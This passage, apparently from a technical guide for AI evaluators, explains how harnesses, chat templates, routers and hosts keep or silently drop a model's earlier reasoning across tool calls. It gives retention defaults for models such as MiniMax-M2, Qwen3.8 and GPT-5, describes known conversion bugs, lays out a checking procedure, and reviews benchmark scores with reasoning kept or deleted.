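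M2's reasoning starts out as part of its ordinary text, so whether a harness keeps it can depend on the server. If the server leaves the output whole, a harness that copies only the text field of each reply sends the reasoning back with the next request. The same harness loses the reasoning if the server runs a reasoning parser, which moves it to a separate field. A server upgrade that seems only to reformat the output could therefore lower the agent's score.

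MiniMax's own service returns reasoning separately, in `reasoning_details` through its OpenAI-compatible interface and in thinking blocks through its Anthropic-compatible one. With either interface, the harness has to send the reasoning back. MiniMax says many users fail to do this because of the standard Chat Completions format.

MiniMax's training system keeps M2's full output, including its thinking, in the history for the next step. MiniMax also varied the harness for many of the training tasks so that the model would not depend on one arrangement of tools. In the model card, MiniMax still warns against removing the reasoning, so it evidently does not expect this variety to make M2 robust to losing it.

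### GLM, Kimi K2 Thinking and gpt-oss

Z.ai's GLM-4.7 can either keep or clear reasoning from earlier user turns. By default, the ordinary API clears it, while the endpoint for Z.ai's coding subscription keeps it. To keep it on the ordinary API, a harness must set `clear_thinking` to false and send the reasoning back complete and unchanged. An evaluator who tests GLM-4.7 through the ordinary API may therefore measure a different setting from the one subscribers use.

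The chat templates for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and OpenAI's gpt-oss models drop the reasoning that led up to the model's last completed answer, rather than using the last user message as the cutoff. During an uninterrupted tool loop, they keep the reasoning, as Qwen3's template does, because the model has not yet answered. Both developers tell programmers to pass the reasoning back to the model during such a loop.

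The table lists the defaults for reasoning from earlier user turns. All these models can use reasoning from the current tool loop if the harness returns it.

| Model | Reasoning field | Earlier user turns, by default | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | `reasoning_content` | Removed | None documented |
| DeepSeek V4 | `reasoning_content` | Kept with tools, removed without | `drop_thinking`, which works only without tools |
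| Qwen3 | `reasoning_content` | Removed | None |
| Qwen3.6 | `reasoning_content` | Removed | `preserve_thinking` |
| Qwen3.8 | `reasoning_content` or `reasoning` | Kept | `preserve_thinking` |
| MiniMax-M2 | Tags in the text, `reasoning_details` or thinking blocks | MiniMax asks the harness to return it | None documented |
| GLM-4.7 | `reasoning_content` | Removed on the ordinary API, kept on the coding endpoint | `clear_thinking` |
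| Kimi K2 Thinking | `reasoning_content` | Removed once the model has answered | None |
| gpt-oss | `thinking` | Removed once the model has answered | None |

DeepSeek and Qwen both changed their retention rules between versions, so evaluators should not assume that Kimi K3 uses the same rules as K2 Thinking, or that MiniMax M3 uses the same rules as M2. The chat template that comes with each model's weights is the best guide to its rules.

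### When tool results arrive as user messages

Templates that strip reasoning from earlier turns depend on the harness to label its messages correctly. Some harnesses, including Terminus and Roo Code, have the model write commands in its ordinary reply instead of using its tool-calling format, then send each result back as a user message. The template treats each result as a new user request, so it removes all the earlier reasoning at every step, although the rule is meant to remove it only between user turns.

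DeepSeek warns about this for V3.2 and V4 and recommends turning reasoning off in such harnesses, but that may not give the best score. In Mouseli and Moayedi's file-system test, reasoning before each command helped Qwen3-8B greatly even though the harness deleted it afterwards. An evaluator who has to use Terminus could test with reasoning on and off.

The problem also makes published scores harder to reproduce. DeepSeek tested V4 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, with an in-house harness that gives the model a command tool and a file-editing tool. That harness probably preserves the reasoning, so someone who repeats the test in Terminus might get a lower score from the same weights.

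Qwen, by contrast, used Terminus for its Terminal-Bench results and reports 73.0 for Qwen3.8-27B against 63.4 for Qwen3.6-27B. If both models ran at their defaults and Terminus returned their reasoning, Qwen3.8 kept it throughout each task while Qwen3.6 lost it at every step, so part of the 9.6-point gain could come from the template. Qwen's benchmark notes omit the retention setting, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from the template.

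The same mechanism can also preserve reasoning throughout a conversation. In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash send each message by calling a tool and receive the other person's reply as the tool's result. This made the whole conversation one tool loop, with all the reasoning retained. In the ordinary format they used for comparison, each reply was a user message and the earlier reasoning was absent.

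In one of their tests, the model haggled as a buyer. They scored each deal on a scale where 1 means the buyer's target price and 0 means the midpoint between the buyer's and seller's targets. Qwen's average rose from 0.51 in the ordinary format to 0.73 in the tool format, and DeepSeek's rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Across their four kinds of conversation, both models also wrote 42–82% less reasoning per decision in the tool format.

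Retention explains only part of this. When Chen and colleagues kept Qwen's reasoning in an ordinary conversation, the tool format still did better on all four main measures. A message's label therefore seems to affect how a model behaves as well as whether its earlier reasoning is kept. Evaluators who switch a harness from user messages to proper tool results change both, so they shouldn't attribute the whole difference in score to retained reasoning.

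### The same weights at different hosts

A hosting company can add its own retention rule on top of the template's. Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models, lets customers choose a rule through its `reasoning_history` setting. For Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8, its server first removes the reasoning that the chosen rule excludes, then sets `preserve_thinking` in the template to match.

| `reasoning_history` | `preserve_thinking` | Earlier user turns | Current tool loop |
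|---|---|---|---|
| `preserved` | true | Kept | Kept |
| `interleaved` | false | Removed | Kept |
| `disabled` | false | Removed | Removed, leaving empty reasoning blocks |
| Not set | Not sent | Template's default: removed in Qwen3.6, kept in Qwen3.8 | Kept |

Here `interleaved` means turn-level deletion and `disabled` means step-level deletion. The name `disabled` is easy to misread, because the setting removes old reasoning from the prompt but the model can still reason before its next action. The last row matters most to evaluators who have never heard of the setting, because replacing Qwen3.6 with Qwen3.8 changes the retention rule even if they change nothing else.

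These modes work only on reasoning that the harness sends back. Fireworks advises programmers to add the complete message object from each reply to the history, since it is easy to omit `reasoning_content` when rebuilding a message by hand. It says this is safe with any model, because models that can't use the extra reasoning ignore it.

With `preserve_thinking` on, Qwen's template adds an empty block (an opening tag, a blank line and a closing tag) to each earlier assistant message that has no reasoning. Messages in the current tool loop have a block in every mode. So if the harness in the billing example fails to return r₁ to r₃, Qwen3.8 receives three commands, each preceded by an empty block.

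Qwen3's template also uses the empty block when an evaluator switches reasoning off, printing it at the start of the reply so that the model answers directly. If a harness loses a Qwen model's reasoning, the history may therefore show the model acting without thinking. The effect probably depends on whether the model was trained on such histories. *Enhanced Qwen 3.8 Chat Templates for vLLM* describes the closed block, empty or not, as the format that Qwen3.8 learned.

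Evaluators who delete reasoning on purpose can either leave the empty reasoning tags in the prompt or remove them too. Two teams could therefore both report that they "deleted the reasoning" from Qwen3.8 even though they gave it different text.

Customers who fine-tune a model on Fireworks also choose a history mode for training. The training conversations either keep reasoning across user turns or drop it at each new user message. Fireworks recommends using the same mode for training and serving. An evaluator who receives a fine-tuned model therefore needs to ask which mode its makers used, since the original developer's model card may no longer apply.

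Other hosts and programs have their own defaults and advice:

- LM Studio's *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, a page for people who run the model on their own computers, lists a "Drop Thinking" switch that is off by default. DeepSeek's own scripts have the equivalent setting on for conversations without tools.
- Tencent Cloud tells programmers in one guide to return only the visible text in multi-turn conversations, and not `reasoning_content`. In another of its guides, it says that they must return the reasoning during a series of tool calls. A programmer who reads only the first could build an agent that forgets its reasoning at every step.

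Hosts can also differ in how long the model reasons, which could be mistaken for an effect of retention. According to vLLM's guide *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, DeepSeek's API translates the effort level `high` into 75 on a scale of 1 to 100, while vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, translates it into 50. A team that moves from the API to its own vLLM server would therefore get less reasoning from an identical request. vLLM also accepts the number itself, so the team can request 75 directly before comparing retention settings.

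## Checking what the model receives from the harness

Developers and hosts publish rules for handling a model's reasoning, but whether the rules are followed depends on every program between the model's reply and the next prompt. Many of these programs can drop the reasoning without raising an error. In the billing example, the diagnosis in r₃ reaches the fourth step only if the harness reads it from the reply, stores it, converts it to the API's format and sends it, and the host and the chat template then leave it in the prompt.

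### Losses when a harness converts messages

A harness can lose the model's reasoning through its choice of API, before any other code runs. In November 2025, a week after releasing M2, MiniMax reported that many programs lost the model's reasoning by using the Chat Completions API, and that many others left it out even though they used the Anthropic format, which can carry it. MiniMax gave no count of the faulty programs. It began helping OpenRouter, Ollama, Cline and other companies test and correct their software.

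A harness that supports several developers' models usually stores replies in its own format and converts them back for each request. A mistake in that conversion can remove nearly all of an agent's reasoning. The patch *fix: update pi-ai reasoning replay patch* corrects one such mistake in pi-ai, a library that connects agents to different models. For OpenAI models, the old code sent reasoning back only if the same reply also contained visible text, but most replies in an agent run contain only tool calls. If a₁, a₂ and a₃ in the billing example had no text beside them, the model would have lost r₁, r₂ and r₃. Testing in an ordinary chat would not have revealed the bug.

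The rule came from OpenAI's requirement that another item follow each reasoning item. The programmers thought that item had to be a text message, but a tool call also satisfies the requirement. The same misunderstanding appears in a proposed change to LlamaIndex, a library for building applications on language models. In February 2026, the programmer martinalupini wrote *fix-openai-toolcall-after-thinking* to stop 400 errors that occurred when a model reasoned and then called a tool. LlamaIndex was sending back only the ID of each reasoning item, so the server could not find the item if the request had told OpenAI to store nothing.

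The first version of the change removed all reasoning items from the history, on the grounds that they were internal to the model and useless in later requests. A LlamaIndex maintainer objected that, according to OpenAI's API reference, programmers should include them. martinalupini then revised the change to omit reasoning only when `store` is false, and also found an example in OpenAI's documentation of a reasoning item followed directly by a tool call. The proposal was still open on 19 February 2026. The revised version would stop the errors and the agent would appear to work, but the model would lose its earlier reasoning. When `store` is false, OpenAI stores nothing, so the model receives that reasoning only if the harness returns the encrypted copy.

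Other conversions keep the text of the reasoning but lose its structure. TanStack AI, a library for web programmers, merged the thinking blocks from several steps into one, according to *fix(ai, ai-anthropic): thinking blocks missing on turn 2+ in tool loops* (imsherrill, 2026). The proposed fix keeps one block per step and saves Anthropic's signatures in the history. Without the signatures, the harness might still show the reasoning to the user, but Claude's server would have nothing to decrypt.

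### Routers and hosts

A router accepts requests in one format and forwards them to different providers. It has to translate the reasoning as well as the messages. Providers attach reasoning in different places, according to *reasoning.rs*, a source file in the agent library clark_agent. A router that converts only text and tool calls therefore drops Gemini's signatures and Claude's thinking blocks.

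LLM-Rosetta's *Provider Reasoning Behavior* describes a converter that stores each provider's signatures as metadata beside the message, so that a program written for Anthropic's format can use a Google model and still send back a valid history. But if the router switches from Claude to Gemini mid-run, Gemini can't decrypt Claude's reasoning, even if the conversion preserves every signature.

Whether a model receives its earlier reasoning can also depend on the route used to call it. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that until October 2026, Inspect lost the reasoning of Grok and of Meta's Muse models between turns when it called them through the proxy of LiteLLM, a widely used router. An evaluator who tested Grok through the proxy and then through xAI's API could have mistaken any gain from the preserved reasoning for an improvement in the model.

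Routers can alter other settings too. LiteLLM's *'Thinking' / 'Reasoning Content'* includes an example of tool calls with Claude Sonnet 5 that turns on `modify_params`, which lets LiteLLM change a request's parameters before forwarding it. OpenRouter passes on OpenAI's setting for reasoning from earlier user turns, but its type checks accept unrecognised values, so they wouldn't flag a typo such as `all_turn` for `all_turns`.

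The host and the template can each remove reasoning after the request leaves the router, sometimes one after the other. An automated answer on vLLM's forum, under the question *can we preserve reasoning state across turns for multi-turn conversations*, describes a bug that dropped gpt-oss's reasoning twice. vLLM's programmers have since fixed it, but on an older version the server could discard the reasoning even if the evaluator returned all of it.

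Servers for closed models may also remove reasoning on purpose, so a log of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 could contain reasoning from ten user turns even though the model received only the reasoning from the latest turn.

### Saved sessions and shortened histories

Many harnesses save a run to disk so that it can continue later, and the saved copy may be less complete than the one in memory. The code change *fix(providers): preserve OpenAI-compatible reasoning history* (code-yeongyu, 2026) repaired a command-line agent that had not saved thinking blocks from non-streaming replies, which arrive whole instead of piece by piece, so the reasoning disappeared at the next turn. Because the fix concerned only non-streaming replies, an evaluator who tested the agent with streaming on might have missed the problem.

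Shortening a history can separate reasoning from the messages that depend on it. In *Agent Builder Error 400 missing reasoning items*, a user of OpenAI's tool for building agents reports an error about a message without its "required 'reasoning' item". The error appeared only in long conversations, so the user guessed that the tool had removed the reasoning when it trimmed the thread. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, and the user got the same result with GPT-4.1 models, which do not write separate reasoning.

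### A harness that discards reasoning by default

The losses described so far were mostly accidents, but the changelog of forge (2026) records a deliberate choice. forge is a Python library that checks model replies and repairs malformed tool calls, mainly for models that people run on their own machines. It used to send all captured reasoning back at every later step. Version 0.7.5 (June 2026) added a `reasoning_replay` setting with the values `full`, `keep-last` and `none`.

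forge's developers reran their published set of evaluations before choosing the default. They found that dropping the reasoning saved tokens without lowering quality, so they chose `none`. This is better evidence than most harnesses offer for their defaults, but it covers only forge's own tasks and models, and the library's repairs may prevent some of the errors that lost reasoning would otherwise cause. MiniMax found large losses on longer tasks with M2. Anyone who upgrades to version 0.7.5 without setting `reasoning_replay` switches from keeping all reasoning to keeping none.

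### The `reasoning_history` setting in Inspect

Inspect has a similar setting called `reasoning_history`. It controls how much earlier reasoning Inspect includes when it calls the model, and has four values:

- `none` removes all earlier reasoning.
- `all` includes all of it.
- `last` includes only the most recent reasoning. UK AISI suggests it for runs in which reasoning would otherwise fill the context window.
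- `auto`, the default, uses a rule chosen for the provider.

Before the fourth step of the billing run, `last` would keep r₃ and remove r₁ and r₂. Step-level deletion would keep less reasoning, while turn-level deletion would keep all three, as would keeping everything.

UK AISI introduced `auto` in March 2025 as a "provider specific recommended default", without listing the defaults. Its *Model APIs* names the two functions that determine them, `auto_reasoning_history()` and `force_reasoning_history()`, both of which each provider's class can override. The first supplies the rule for `auto`. The second, judging by its name, lets a provider's code impose a rule regardless of the evaluator's choice. That would make sense for Gemini 3, whose server rejects a tool loop without signatures. Evaluators should therefore read both functions in the version they use, and check a request before assuming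 that `none` deletes the reasoning.

Changelog entries give some further detail by provider:

- For OpenAI, Inspect switched all reasoning models to the Responses API in April 2025. It also turned on storage by default so that the models could use their earlier reasoning.
- For Google, it added support for thought signatures in September 2025.
- For Anthropic, it fixed a bug in October 2026 that affected Claude models Inspect did not recognise. If an agent's tools changed during a run, the request failed with an invalid signature error.

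Inspect can send back only the reasoning it has captured. It captures fields named `reasoning` or `reasoning_content`, text between think tags, and the thinking blocks that some APIs return. UK AISI's list doesn't include MiniMax's `reasoning_details` field, so anyone who tests M2 through MiniMax's OpenAI-compatible interface should check that Inspect captures it. With vLLM, the evaluator also has to name the right reasoning parser, such as `qwen3`, and can set template switches through `default_chat_template_kwargs`. On tasks with several user messages, Qwen3.6 needs `reasoning_history` set to `all` and also needs `preserve_thinking`.

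Inspect can also run outside agents, such as Codex, through its agent bridge, which passes their model calls to Inspect. In this setup, the outside agent assembles the history. A filter on the bridge can change the model's replies before the agent receives them. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.model*, the filter may remove reasoning but not edit it. Inspect's log keeps the original reply, while later steps use the filtered one. If the filter removed reasoning, an evaluator who read only the logged replies would see reasoning that the agent never received.

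### What compaction does to reasoning

Compaction shortens a long history so that a run can continue. Inspect starts it by default when the input reaches 90% of the model's context window. UK AISI's *Compaction* describes five strategies, which treat reasoning differently:

| Strategy | Effect on earlier reasoning |
|---|---|
| `CompactionEdit` | Clears thinking blocks except in the latest assistant turn, then clears older tool results |
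| `CompactionTrim` | Drops the oldest messages and any reasoning in them; keeps 80% of messages by default |
| `CompactionSummary` | Replaces the conversation with a summary, so only conclusions in the summary survive |
| `CompactionNative` | Hands the history to OpenAI's or Anthropic's own compaction service |
| `CompactionAuto` | Uses the native service if there is one, otherwise a summary |

`CompactionEdit` removes reasoning before anything else. A run can therefore keep all its reasoning for the first hundred steps and then lose most of it at once, even with `reasoning_history` set to `all`. An evaluator can prevent this by setting `keep_thinking_turns` to `"all"`, but the strategy then has to remove tool results to save space.

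Compaction changes only the model's input, and the agent keeps its full history. The saved conversation therefore can't show what the model received after compaction.

Compaction may also start earlier than expected. If Inspect has no record of a model's context window, it prints a warning and defaults to 128,000 tokens, so compaction begins at 115,200. That is less than an eighth of what a model with a million-token window can hold. Until October 2026, Inspect also counted returned reasoning twice for OpenAI models, so keeping reasoning could trigger compaction, which then removed the reasoning. For example, a 200,000-token history that included 60,000 tokens of reasoning would have counted as 260,000.

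### A checking procedure

A short test run with three or four tool calls is enough to find most of these faults. The evaluator should use the same harness version, route and settings as the real evaluation.

1. Log the raw request as close to the model as possible. Inspect can record both the raw request and the raw response in its transcript, but a custom provider has to return them explicitly. If the requests go through a router, log what leaves the router. The harness's own message list may differ from the request, and before a fix in October 2026, Inspect's logged inputs could change when an agent later edited a message.

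2. Match each reasoning block in a response with one in the next request. Compare the text, signature or ID as well as the number of blocks, since a harness could send the same block twice and omit another. An empty reasoning field counts as a loss if the response contained reasoning. If the request uses `previous_response_id`, the blocks are on OpenAI's server and the request will contain none.

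3. For an open-weight model, render the chat template offline. Hugging Face's Transformers library does this with `apply_chat_template`, which returns readable text if `tokenize` is false. Pass it the logged messages, the tool definitions and the server's template switches, then search the output for the reasoning. Render the history once where it ends in a tool result and again after adding a new user message, because many templates treat the two differently. For DeepSeek V4, use the Python scripts that come with the weights.

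4. Compare the growth of the input with the number of reasoning tokens. This also works for closed models, whose final prompt the evaluator can't read.

5. For an open-weight model, plant a fact in the reasoning and see whether it reaches the model.

The test run should also include every event that could change the history in the real evaluation, such as an automatic "Continue" message, several tool calls in one reply, a saved and reloaded session, and compaction. An evaluator can trigger compaction in a short test run by lowering its threshold.

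### Working through a token count

Let Iₜ be the number of input tokens at step t, and let |rₜ|, |aₜ| and |oₜ| be the lengths in tokens of the reasoning, the action and the tool result. The amount of growth that the action and the tool result do not explain is

Iₜ₊₁ − Iₜ − |aₜ| − |oₜ|

This remainder is about |rₜ| if the model receives its latest reasoning, and only a few tokens, for the markers around messages, if the reasoning is missing. Most APIs include reasoning in their count of output tokens, so |aₜ| is the output count minus the reasoning count.

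Suppose the billing agent's log contains these figures:

| Step | Input | Reasoning | Action | Tool result | Next input | Unexplained growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,400 | 95 | 35 | 60 | 2,505 | 10 |
| 2 | 2,505 | 120 | 40 | 900 | 3,455 | 10 |
| 3 | 3,455 | 600 | 40 | 70 | 3,575 | 10 |

At step 3, the input grew by 120 tokens. The tool call and its result account for 110 of them, and the remaining 10 are too few to include the 600 tokens of reasoning. The harness returned none of the 815 reasoning tokens the model wrote over the three steps. If it had returned them all, the growth not explained by tool calls and their results would have been 105, 130 and 610 tokens at steps 1, 2 and 3, and the fourth request would have contained 4,390 tokens instead of 3,575.

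Under Inspect's `last` setting, the new reasoning would replace the old at each step, giving 105, 35 and 490 tokens. Until a new user message arrived, turn-level deletion would look the same as keeping everything. After that message, the input would be 815 tokens smaller than expected.

Step 3 is the most informative because the reasoning is long and the tool result is short. At step 2, a 10% error in the length of the tool result would be 90 tokens, nearly as much as the reasoning. The evaluator should therefore count tool results with the model's own tokenizer or the provider's counting service. Inspect's `count_tokens()` does this for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, but for other providers it only estimates the count with a general-purpose tokenizer.

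The input token count must include cached tokens, which some APIs list separately. Inspect's `input_context_tokens` field includes them. When one model call involves several requests, this field gives the size of a single request, whereas Inspect's usage figures add the requests together. Evaluators should not count the tokens in a reasoning summary, since the summary may be much shorter than the original reasoning.

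A provider could also count returned reasoning in an unusual way. If the API permits it, the evaluator can check by sending the same history twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and comparing the input token counts. If they differ by about the length of the reasoning, the provider counts it as input. If they are the same, the server may have ignored the reasoning or left it out of the count, and the evaluator has to look for other evidence.

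### Planting a fact in the reasoning

With an open-weight model, the evaluator can write part of the reasoning, for example by replacing the model with a small program that returns a prepared tool call and the reasoning "The code word is heron-4172." The harness runs the tool and prepares its next request. If "heron-4172" is missing from that request, the harness lost the reasoning. This test doesn't require judging the model's behaviour and could run automatically whenever someone updates the harness.

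To test the server and template as well, the evaluator sends the request on to the real model and has it report the code word. The word must appear only in the reasoning, and it should be random so that the model can't guess it. It is better to ask for the word in the original task, for example by telling the model to include any code word from its earlier reasoning in its second tool call. If a new user message asks for it instead, a template such as Qwen3's deletes the word before the model can answer, and the test fails even though the model could see its reasoning throughout the tool loop.

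A model that fails to report a word placed in its earlier reasoning may have ignored the instruction to report it. As a control, the evaluator can repeat the test with the word in visible text. If the model reports the word from the text but not from the reasoning in repeated trials, the reasoning is probably missing from the prompt. The evaluator can confirm this by checking the rendered template.

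When a closed model's reasoning is encrypted, the raw request and the token count are more reliable checks than asking the model to recall something from that reasoning. Evaluators can't plant a fact in the encrypted reasoning. If they ask the model to think of a number and state it at a later step, it might invent a new one, and they couldn't compare it with the original.

### Symptoms in transcripts

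Lost reasoning can leave traces in a transcript. The agent may open the same file again, repeat a diagnosis, return to a hypothesis it had ruled out or abandon a plan without explanation. It may also begin its reasoning at each step by restating the whole task. In the Google forum thread *Thinking with multi-turn conversation*, a programmer reports that, from its thought summaries, Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to analyse the problem from scratch at every stage of automated coding tasks.

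This could mean that the model had lost its earlier reasoning. But the programmer saw only summaries, which may omit references to earlier steps, and a model may also restate a problem out of habit, even when its context still contains all its earlier reasoning.

An agent may reread a file for several other reasons. The file may have changed, or the agent may be checking its own edit. The harness may have cut the tool result short. Inspect limits tool output to 16 kilobytes by default, so an agent may need to reopen a long file to see the rest. Compaction may also have removed the file's contents but kept the reasoning about them.

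Faults elsewhere in the harness can be mistaken for lost reasoning because they can produce the same behaviour. In October 2026, UK AISI fixed a bug in which Gemini models kept repeating tool calls when Inspect reached them through LiteLLM. The cause was a hint about function calling that had been added to the prompt.

A transcript without these symptoms doesn't prove that the harness kept the reasoning, either, because the model may have managed without it. Symptoms are most useful for deciding which runs to check first. If an agent reads `dates.py` three times, the evaluator can check whether the requests before the second and third reads contain r₂ and r₃.

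## Scores when reasoning is deleted after each tool call

In published tests, step-level deletion has both lowered and raised scores. Without its earlier reasoning, MiniMax's M2 scored 23 percentage points lower on one benchmark, while Qwen3-8B scored 3.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified. Few of the tests were published with the number of runs behind each score, and most come from companies or research teams that had something to gain from the result.

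The tests also differ in what they compare. A SWE-bench task has a single user message, so an evaluator either keeps the reasoning between tool calls or deletes it. Customer-service benchmarks have many user messages, so "keeping the reasoning" can mean keeping all of it or only the reasoning since the latest user message.

### MiniMax-M2 on five benchmarks

In November 2025, MiniMax published M2's scores with the earlier reasoning kept and discarded:

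| Benchmark | Task | Kept | Discarded | Deletion effect | Share of the lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair real software bugs | 69.4 | 67.2 | +2.2 | 3.3% |
| Tau² | Serve a simulated customer | 87 | 64 | +23 | 35.9% |
| BrowseComp | Find obscure facts on the web | 44.0 | 31.4 | +12.6 | 40.1% |
| GAIA | Answer questions that need several tools | 75.7 | 67.9 | +7.8 | 11.5% |
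| xBench | Answer research questions | 72.0 | 66.0 | +6.0 | 9.1% |

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so the 2.2-point gap is 11 tasks, a difference that chance could produce in a single pair of runs. The 7.8-point gap on GAIA is eight questions if the 2025 test used the same 103-question version as MiniMax's later technical report. MiniMax does not give the number of runs, the harness or the context limit for any of the five comparisons.

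The exact deletion rule is not in the 2025 post either. MiniMax describes step-level deletion in its May 2026 technical report, and the 2025 figures probably come from the same procedure.

In its technical report, MiniMax names deep search and software engineering as areas where keeping the reasoning helped most, but gives no figures for this comparison. The 2025 figures support this for deep search, although software engineering had the smallest gain of the five, both in points and as a proportion. That gain of 2.2 points is the only published figure for M2 on software engineering. MiniMax may have tested a later M2 model or a harder coding benchmark for the report, but does not say so.

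### Customer-service tasks

OpenAI's comparison for GPT-5 uses Tau-bench, which Tau² extends. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* reports retail scores of 73.9% through Chat Completions and 78.2% through the Responses API with `previous_response_id`, a gain of 4.3 percentage points, or 5.8% of the lower score. Neither figure for the gain rounds to the 5% that Coffey and Mital report, so they may have used other parts of the benchmark or other runs.

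The retail part has 115 tasks, so a difference of 4.3 points is about five tasks. OpenAI says the improvements it saw after switching interfaces were statistically significant, but does not report which test it used or how many runs it did.

The Responses API by default ignores GPT-5's reasoning from earlier user turns, so the 4.3 points measure only the value of keeping the reasoning produced since the customer's latest message.

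Nvidia's developers compared the same two settings on Tau² with their own model. According to *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the official Tau² code removes all earlier reasoning before each call. The developers changed the code to keep the reasoning since the latest user message, and found that the model consistently scored 3–5 points lower with the official version. They reported their final results with the changed code. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) repeats the passage almost word for word, so it should not count as a second measurement.

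Evaluators who run the official Tau² code unchanged delete the reasoning after every tool call, perhaps without knowing it. Two laboratories' scores for the same model may therefore differ by several points.

M2 lost 23 points on Tau², several times more than GPT-5 or Nemotron did. One reason may be that MiniMax asks users to return all of M2's reasoning, so M2's "kept" run probably included reasoning from earlier user turns. The other two models did not have that older reasoning in either condition. Li and colleagues found that some models depend heavily on it.

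The choice of tasks may also matter. Tau² has retail, airline and telecom parts, and another model plays the customer. In *AutoForge* (2025), a paper on training agents in synthetic environments, replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 as the simulated customer raised the agent's telecom score from 76.3 to 90.4 but added only 1.5 points in retail and airline. In telecom, unlike in the other two parts, the customer also has tools to operate, so a weak customer model can ruin the run. MiniMax doesn't say which part of Tau² or which customer model it used to get its 23 points, so readers can't tell which tasks the figure applies to.

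### Software tasks

OpenAI reported the gain of about 3% on SWE-bench in its May 2025 article on o3 and o4-mini. It used the same prompt and setup in both conditions, but does not state which model or which version of SWE-bench it tested. If the 3% is a relative increase, it would be about 2 points on a score of 65%, close to M2's 2.2 points.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, reports a much larger figure. When it removed the reasoning of GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI trained for coding agents, performance fell by 30% on Cursor Bench, its internal set of tests. Cursor doesn't give the scores or the number of runs. The 30% could be a relative drop, which would take a score of 60 to 42, or a drop in percentage points, which would take it to 30.

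Cursor contrasts this with a 3% loss that it says OpenAI observed for GPT-5 on SWE-bench. But OpenAI's published 3% comes from an article about o3 and o4-mini that predates GPT-5. Cursor, which works closely with OpenAI, may have seen a separate result or may have attributed the older figure to the wrong model. Either way, the two percentages come from different benchmarks and harnesses, so they do not show that GPT-5-Codex depends on its reasoning ten times as much as GPT-5 does.

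A large loss still has a plausible explanation. According to Cursor, the Codex models cannot write ordinary messages to the user until the end of a turn. When the harness deletes their reasoning, the only text of their own that remains is the arguments of their tool calls. Cursor describes symptoms such as lost subgoals and tool calls in the wrong order, and has added an alert to tell its engineers when reasoning goes missing.

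In *SWE-AGILE*, Lian, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect with Qwen3-8B. They ran the model as Alibaba released it, in a harness based on R2E-Gym, a training environment for coding agents. Each run on SWE-bench Verified was limited to 60 steps and a context of 65,536 tokens, and each score is the mean of two runs.

| Setting | Average steps | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier reasoning kept | 26.08 | 12.42% |
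| Only the current step's reasoning | 15.77 | 15.83% |

The model scored 3.4 points higher when its reasoning was deleted after each tool call. The percentages fit 79 solved tasks out of 499 with reasoning deleted and 62 with it kept, a gap of about 17 tasks. The model took two-thirds more steps when its reasoning was kept.

In the same table, Qwen3-8B scores 0.03% with reasoning switched off. This is probably a misprint for 3%, since solving just one task in two runs would give 0.1%. If so, reasoning at each step raised the model's score by about 13 points, even though the harness then discarded it. Mouseli and Moayedi found the same pattern with this model in their file-system test.

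In the current-step setting, each reply also contained a short visible thought that justified the action. Harnesses of this kind normally keep such text in the history, so even after its reasoning was deleted, the model could still read a brief account of what it had been doing. Even so, it wrote about 1,075 tokens of reasoning per step, and Lian and colleagues attribute much of this to working out the state of the task again.

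Lian and colleagues give two possible explanations for the lower score with reasoning kept. The main one is that models use information less well when it is in the middle of a long prompt, a problem known as "lost in the middle". They also suspect that Qwen3's post-training contributed. They present the result as confirming the first explanation, but they did not vary the length of the context or the position of the reasoning, so the lower score could have other causes.

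One of those causes is the context limit. At 1,075 tokens per step, 26 steps would produce about 28,000 tokens of reasoning. That is over two-fifths of the available context, before counting code or test output. The true amount may be lower, because models often write less when their earlier reasoning stays in context. Lian and colleagues do not report how many runs reached the limit. M2's context is three times as long, so M2 could keep far more reasoning.

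The SWE-AGILE test with Qwen3-8B shows that keeping a small model's earlier reasoning can lower its score in a long coding run with a limited context. But *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* reports that the same model gains about 3–5% from its earlier reasoning on BFCL.

Lian and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on a compromise between the two settings. The agent keeps its full reasoning for the last two to five steps and replaces older reasoning with one-line digests that it wrote at the time. The model solved 21.45% of the tasks after supervised training to imitate successful runs, and 24.05% after reinforcement learning. But a much larger Qwen3 model had also written new, more detailed reasoning for the training examples. Supervised training on the original examples, which had only shallow reasoning, left the score at 14.83%. The improvement therefore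 comes from better examples as well as a better retention rule.

### Models trained to use their earlier reasoning

In all these comparisons, the experimenters changed the history given to an already trained model. The same thing happens when a harness loses reasoning during an evaluation, so this is the right test for an evaluator. But it doesn't show whether earlier reasoning is valuable in itself. A model that always had its earlier reasoning during training may do badly without it simply because the history looks unfamiliar. To separate the effect of unfamiliarity from the value of the reasoning, researchers would have to train one model with its earlier reasoning and another without, and test each under the setting it was trained in.

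He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *DeepTool*, did not take this step, as far as their description shows. They trained small models to solve mathematics and science problems by writing and running Python programs. They then compared a variant that carries its reasoning from one program to the next with a variant that discards it, averaging eight attempts at each problem. Keeping the reasoning helped on all seven benchmarks:

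- On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 25.8% to 30.0%. He and colleagues call this a gain of 16.3%, which is relative. In percentage points it is 4.2, or about ten more correct answers in 240 attempts.
- The relative gains were 11.6% on AMC 2023, 11.2% on GPQA-Diamond, 9.0% on AIME 2024 and 3.2% on MATH500.
- The paper also reports gains on OlympiadBench and HMMT 2025, but its text gives no sizes for them.

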